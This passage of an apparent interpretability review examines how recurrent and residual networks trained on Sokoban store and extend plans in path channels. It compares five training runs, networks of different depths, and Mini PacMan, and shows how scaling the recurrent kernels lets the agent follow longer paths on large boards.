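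The unexplained parts weaken the claim further because they include decisions about the whole level, such as when to switch between boxes. If the network has an objective for the whole level, that objective should influence these decisions in particular.

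## Other training runs, other networks and larger boards

Nearly everything known about individual path channels comes from one network, which Taufeeque and colleagues chose for their 2024 paper from five training runs of the same architecture. A run with different random starting weights could have stored its plans differently, so Taufeeque and colleagues later looked for the same structure in four more DRC(3,3) networks.

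### Four more training runs

They did not repeat the hand-made census for the new networks. Instead they used an automatic rule. For each channel, the rule computes the AUC for future box moves and agent moves in each direction, trying different offsets and both signs. It assigns a label if the AUC is above 0.95. Timing then separates the groups:

- *Long-term* channels predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead, and their AUC is higher at 50 steps than for the next step.
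- *Short-term* channels predict moves within the next 10 steps, and their AUC is higher for the next step than at 50.
- *GNA* channels predict only the next move. The rule reads them at the second tick and all other channels at the last.
- *PNA* channels predict the next move from their average over the board.

On the main network, the rule identifies all four PNA channels and three of the four GNA channels. For the box and agent channels, its F1 is 73.7%. It labels 38 of these channels, while the researchers labelled 30 by hand. If the F1 was computed on the two full lists, about 25 channels appear on both, so the rule misses about 5 of the hand-labelled channels and adds about 13 others.

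Some of the additions are probably combined path channels, because the rule has no group for them and a channel that mostly follows one direction can still pass the threshold. The search over offsets can also mislabel an agent channel as a box channel. When the agent pushes a box to the right, both move right from neighbouring squares, so a channel that marks the agent's pushes fits the box label after a shift of one square. This may partly explain why the rule finds 31 box channels and 7 agent channels, while the researchers found 20 and 10.

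| Network | Box | Agent | Short-term | Long-term | GNA | PNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second run | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Third run | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourth run | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth run | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

All five networks have box and agent channels of the expected kinds, in similar numbers. The main network has the most, but the rule's errors on that network are as large as most of the differences between runs.

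The second run has only two long-term channels, fewer than one per direction. It may store some distant pushes in combined channels, or in channels that fall just short of 0.95. The rule seems to undercount, since it finds five long-term channels in the main network, while the hand labels include eight. But the second network may also be unable to store a second push in every direction. Levels where two boxes have to cross the same square would test that.

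The researchers then averaged the kernels between the channels that the rule had found. In every network, the kernels that extend a path in a straight line have high weights in the direction of extension and weights near zero elsewhere. The winner-takes-all pattern, in which each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, is a little less certain. The researchers report it for all the networks in one passage of the appendix, but for most of them in another, where they describe the connections between directions as "negative or weaker". That description could include weak positive connections, which would not suppress the other directions.

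The replication supports the account of how moves are stored more strongly than the account of how the network uses them. It does not include edits to the channels or resets of their memory, so nobody has shown that the new networks depend on these channels as the main one does. It also leaves out the turn kernels, the encoder filters that start and stop paths, backtracking, the transfer from long-term to short-term channels, and the steps from a box's route to the agent's next move.

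### When the structure appears in training

In the main network, the winner-takes-all weights take on their final signs very early. Taufeeque and colleagues followed two averages through the saved copies of the network. One, s, is the average weight from the short-term box channels for a direction to themselves. The other, x, is the average weight between channels for different directions. They combined the two into one number:

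$$
\mathrm{WTA} = \frac{s - x}{|s| + |x|}
$$

For the first 10 million steps, both averages are close to zero and the number is about −1. Then s turns positive and x negative, and the number reaches +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2,000-million-step run. By the end, s is about 0.5 and x about −0.2.

The formula makes this change look more abrupt than it may have been. Whenever s is positive and x is negative, the result is exactly 1, regardless of their size. Averages of 0.01 and −0.01 give (0.01 + 0.01)/(0.01 + 0.01) = 1, the same result as the final 0.5 and −0.2. The jump from −1 to +1 therefore reflects a change of sign, and the suppression may still have been too weak at 19 million steps to settle a conflict. The initial −1 doesn't indicate strength either, because tiny weights of the wrong sign are enough to produce it. The appendix also states that the extension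 kernels form in a separate phase, but it reports measurements only for the winner-takes-all weights.

The network gains much of its skill after the first 100 million training steps. At that point it solved 95.4% of the unfiltered test levels but only 47.9% of the medium validation levels, according to the 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues. Its success rate on the medium levels rose to 66.6% at 500 million steps and 76.6% by the end of training. The winner-takes-all weights kept growing over this period, but nobody has tested whether that growth caused the improvement.

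Bush and colleagues measured more directly when planning begins, though in a different network. They saved copies of the network over the first 50 million of 250 million training transitions. Across these copies, the probe scores of all three layers rose together with the benefit from thinking steps, measured on 1,000 medium levels.

The researchers also measured how much each copy's decoded plan improved between the first and fifteenth ticks of thinking time. Copies whose plans improved more also tended to gain more solved levels, which links the benefit of thinking time to changes that happen while the agent waits. This is still a correlation within one training run, in which neighbouring copies are nearly the same network.

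### Networks with more or fewer layers

The evidence for other networks comes from probes and edits made with probe vectors. Nobody has identified a path channel in any of these networks, so the results can show that a plan exists but not that it has the same simple form.

FAR.AI's DRC(1,1), with one layer and one tick per step, is the smallest network. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box probe on it that reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3). The probe predicts near pushes well but distant ones less well. One would expect this if the network's kernels can extend a path by only one square per step, but it may also be because the probe has only one layer to read.

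The small network otherwise behaves much like the large one. Its plan grows during thinking steps, and six such steps raise its solve rate on medium levels from 28.1% to 33.9%. It also walks in circles at the start of levels. Thinking steps remove about 60% of these cycles, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3), so more of the small network's cycles may be accidental.

Bush and colleagues examined DRC(1,9), which has one layer, and DRC(9,1), which has nine. Both make nine layer updates per step, like the main agent, DRC(3,3). They were trained on 100 million transitions, compared with 250 million for the main agent. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of new unfiltered levels, DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%, and the main agent solved 97.3%.

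In DRC(1,9), the probes predicted both labels well from single squares. Edits with the agent vectors worked very often. Edits with the box vectors worked less often, but still much more often than random edits. But five thinking steps let DRC(1,9) solve only 0.8% more of the medium levels, compared with 5.3% more for DRC(9,1).

DRC(9,1) holds its plan in only some of its layers. Counting from 1, probes can reliably decode box pushes from layers 6, 7 and 8, and agent moves from layers 8 and 9. The network also needs more steps to form a plan than the other two networks. This may be because only three or four layers extend a path, which would limit its growth to three or four squares per step.

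In DRC(9,1), box edits worked better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network selects box routes in layer 6 and only carries them through the later layers. They had to multiply the probe vectors by four to get these results, so the edits were stronger than those in the main agent.

In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared networks of different depths more closely. They trained ConvLSTM agents on another version of Sokoban with four boxes on a 10×10 grid. The agents make a single pass through the layers per step, with no extra ticks. The researchers kept computation per step roughly constant and varied whether they used it for more layers or for more and wider units working in parallel within each layer.

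Agents that carried their state from step to step stopped improving at two to four layers. Agents without this memory needed more layers, and with the largest budget they were still improving at 16, but they always scored lower than agents with memory. An agent with memory can apparently use later steps to do some of the work that an agent without it needs extra layers to do.

To see whether planning is part of that work, Anokhin and colleagues applied Bush and colleagues' square-by-square probes to a two-layer and a four-layer agent, both with memory. They set the probes' cut-offs so that about 93% of the predicted agent moves were correct, and measured what share of the agent's actual future moves the probes found. This share was higher in the four-layer agent at the start of an episode, but the two-layer agent caught up within a few steps. The two agents played almost equally well.

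This is how a path-growing network should behave. If each layer adds one square per step, a path of eight squares growing from one end takes two steps with four layers and four steps with two layers. The shallow agent loses nothing as long as it makes no irreversible push in the meantime, and early moves are often only walking. But the comparison covers only the agent's moves and includes no box pushes or edits. Because the budgets match, the two agents also differ in how much each layer can do, so depth may not be the only cause of the early gap.

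### A network without memory, and another game

A ResNet carries nothing from one step to the next, so it must plan from scratch before every move. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 convolutional blocks and probed it after each block. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block and then got worse, while probes for agent moves improved until about the sixteenth. The researchers infer that the network computes the boxes' routes before the agent's moves, as the DRC does.

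They also decoded the box plan block by block on four levels. By the tenth block, the plan was correct on two of them. In one, the network first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one to another target. Edits worked best at the first block, even though the probes were more accurate at later blocks. Perhaps the network forms a rough plan in the first block and refines it in later ones, so an early change has time to spread.

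If the ResNet extends paths, training must have produced suitable kernels many times over, because each block has its own, whereas a DRC reuses the same kernels at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also report a plan representation in FAR.AI's ResNet that affects its moves. Their other findings about the DRC do not carry over to the ResNet. The benefit from thinking steps, at least, could not, because the ResNet has no state that extra steps could improve.

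The only other game is Mini PacMan, and the results are ambiguous. The agent walks through a 13×13 maze, eats food from every square and avoids ghosts that chase it. After eating a power pill, it can also eat the ghosts for 20 turns. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on this game for 250 million transitions. They first looked for the label they had used in Sokoban for the agent's direction, and found little sign of it. A label that runs to the end of the episode may be a poor choice here, because the food returns after each level and the agent visits most squares again.

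After some experimentation, they found that a better label was whether the agent will visit a square within the next 16 steps. A probe on a single square could predict this, and including the surrounding squares helped little. When the label also included the direction, the surrounding squares helped a lot. The network may spread directions over neighbouring squares, or it may store only a set of squares to visit, from which a wider probe can partly recover the direction. In the second case, the network would lack the feature that defines a path channel in Sokoban.

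In the examples the researchers drew, the marked squares often form a connected path to a pill or to a ghost that the agent can eat. The network seems to change large parts of this path more often than in Sokoban, which makes sense because the ghosts keep moving. The researchers chose the label after others had failed and tried no edits, so the result is more a lead for further work than a second case. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer, an ordinary LSTM or a network for another game could learn an entirely different algorithm.

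### A small replacement for the output network

Larger boards test whether the DRC has learned rules that work anywhere or only rules that work in an 8×8 playing area. Its recurrent layers can run on a board of any size, but the output network has weights only for the 100 squares of a training board.

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output network with a small *action probe*. It computes a score for each move a at each square r and then combines these scores over the whole board:

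$$
p_a(r) = w_a \cdot h(r), \qquad
S_a = \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_r p_a(r) + \lambda_2 \max_r p_a(r) + \lambda_3 \operatorname*{share}_r\,[\,p_a(r) > 0\,] + b_a
$$

Here h(r) is the last layer's hidden state at square r, and the last term in λ is the share of squares with a positive score. The agent makes the move with the highest S. If the three λ are the same for every move, there are 4 × 32 + 3 + 4 = 135 parameters to learn, which matches the size given in the 2025 paper. These 135 can replace the output network's 0.8 million because the PNA channels already show the chosen move on every square.

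The researchers fitted the probe to the output network's choices on 3,000 Boxoban levels. On medium validation levels, it picks the same move 77.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would match all 30 moves of a typical solution less than once in 1,000 attempts. The probe still solves many levels, so a different move must often be harmless, or the network must adjust its plan afterwards.

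They then ran the agent on a public collection of Sokoban levels, with a limit of 1,000 steps:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 squares in both dimensions | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 in one dimension | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 in both dimensions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

One of the solved levels measures 13×17. The 2024 paper says the largest solved levels have three to four times the area of the training levels, while the 2025 paper says two to three times. By either estimate, the recurrent layers work on boards larger than those used in training. The success rate falls on larger levels, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to board size, because larger levels probably also have more boxes and longer solutions. The agent also fails on more than half of the small levels, where board size can't be the reason.

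### Why long paths fade

Taufeeque and colleagues isolated the effect of size with n×n zig-zag levels, which have one obvious but long, winding route. The agent solves these levels up to n = 15 and fails from n = 16, no matter how many thinking steps it gets, so slow planning alone does not explain the failure.

The original network solves the level that illustrated backtracking at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the failure to the path channels. On the 40×40 version, the marks get weaker as the path gets longer, and the path cannot grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. Boxes and targets are never very far apart on the training boards, so the network could do well in training without kernels that keep a mark strong over a longer distance.

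If fading is the problem, stronger kernels should help. The researchers multiplied the weights of the recurrent kernels, which read the hidden states, by 1.2 in every layer, without further training. The agent then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. The scaling did not change the encoder or the action probe, so neither can have caused the agent's earlier failures on those levels.

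An invented example shows why the factor has to be just right. Suppose that a mark keeps 0.8 of its strength with each square that it travels. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 raises this to 0.96, and multiplying it by 1.4 raises it to 1.12. A mark that starts at 1 would then have these strengths if nothing limited it:

| Distance in squares | Original (0.8) | Scaled by 1.2 (0.96) | Scaled by 1.4 (1.12) |
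|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 9.6 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 93 |

With a factor of 1.2, the mark still fades, but more slowly, while a factor of 1.4 makes it grow at every square. The real hidden state cannot exceed 1, so even faint stray marks would rise to that maximum, and the network could no longer distinguish good paths from bad ones.

The real network fails in both of these ways. On much larger levels, the marks fade again despite the factor of 1.2. With 1.4 on the 40×40 level, the plan gets stuck in a loop and cannot backtrack, while activity elsewhere on the board changes chaotically from step to step. (The main text of the 2025 paper credits the factor of 1.4 with stabilising longer paths, but its appendix attributes the solved levels to 1.2.)

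The repair supports the account of plan extension, because the researchers used that account to predict which weights to change. The repair is not very specific, though, because they scaled all the kernels that read hidden states, including those of unlabelled channels. Scaling only the path-channel kernels worked less well, perhaps because the signals that stop a path at walls and targets have to grow along with the path, and some of those signals come from the entity channels. Both kinds of test level are also hand-built, with long routes and little else to work out. Running the scaled network on the public collection would show how many of the network's failures on large boards come from fading and how many from harder puzzles.
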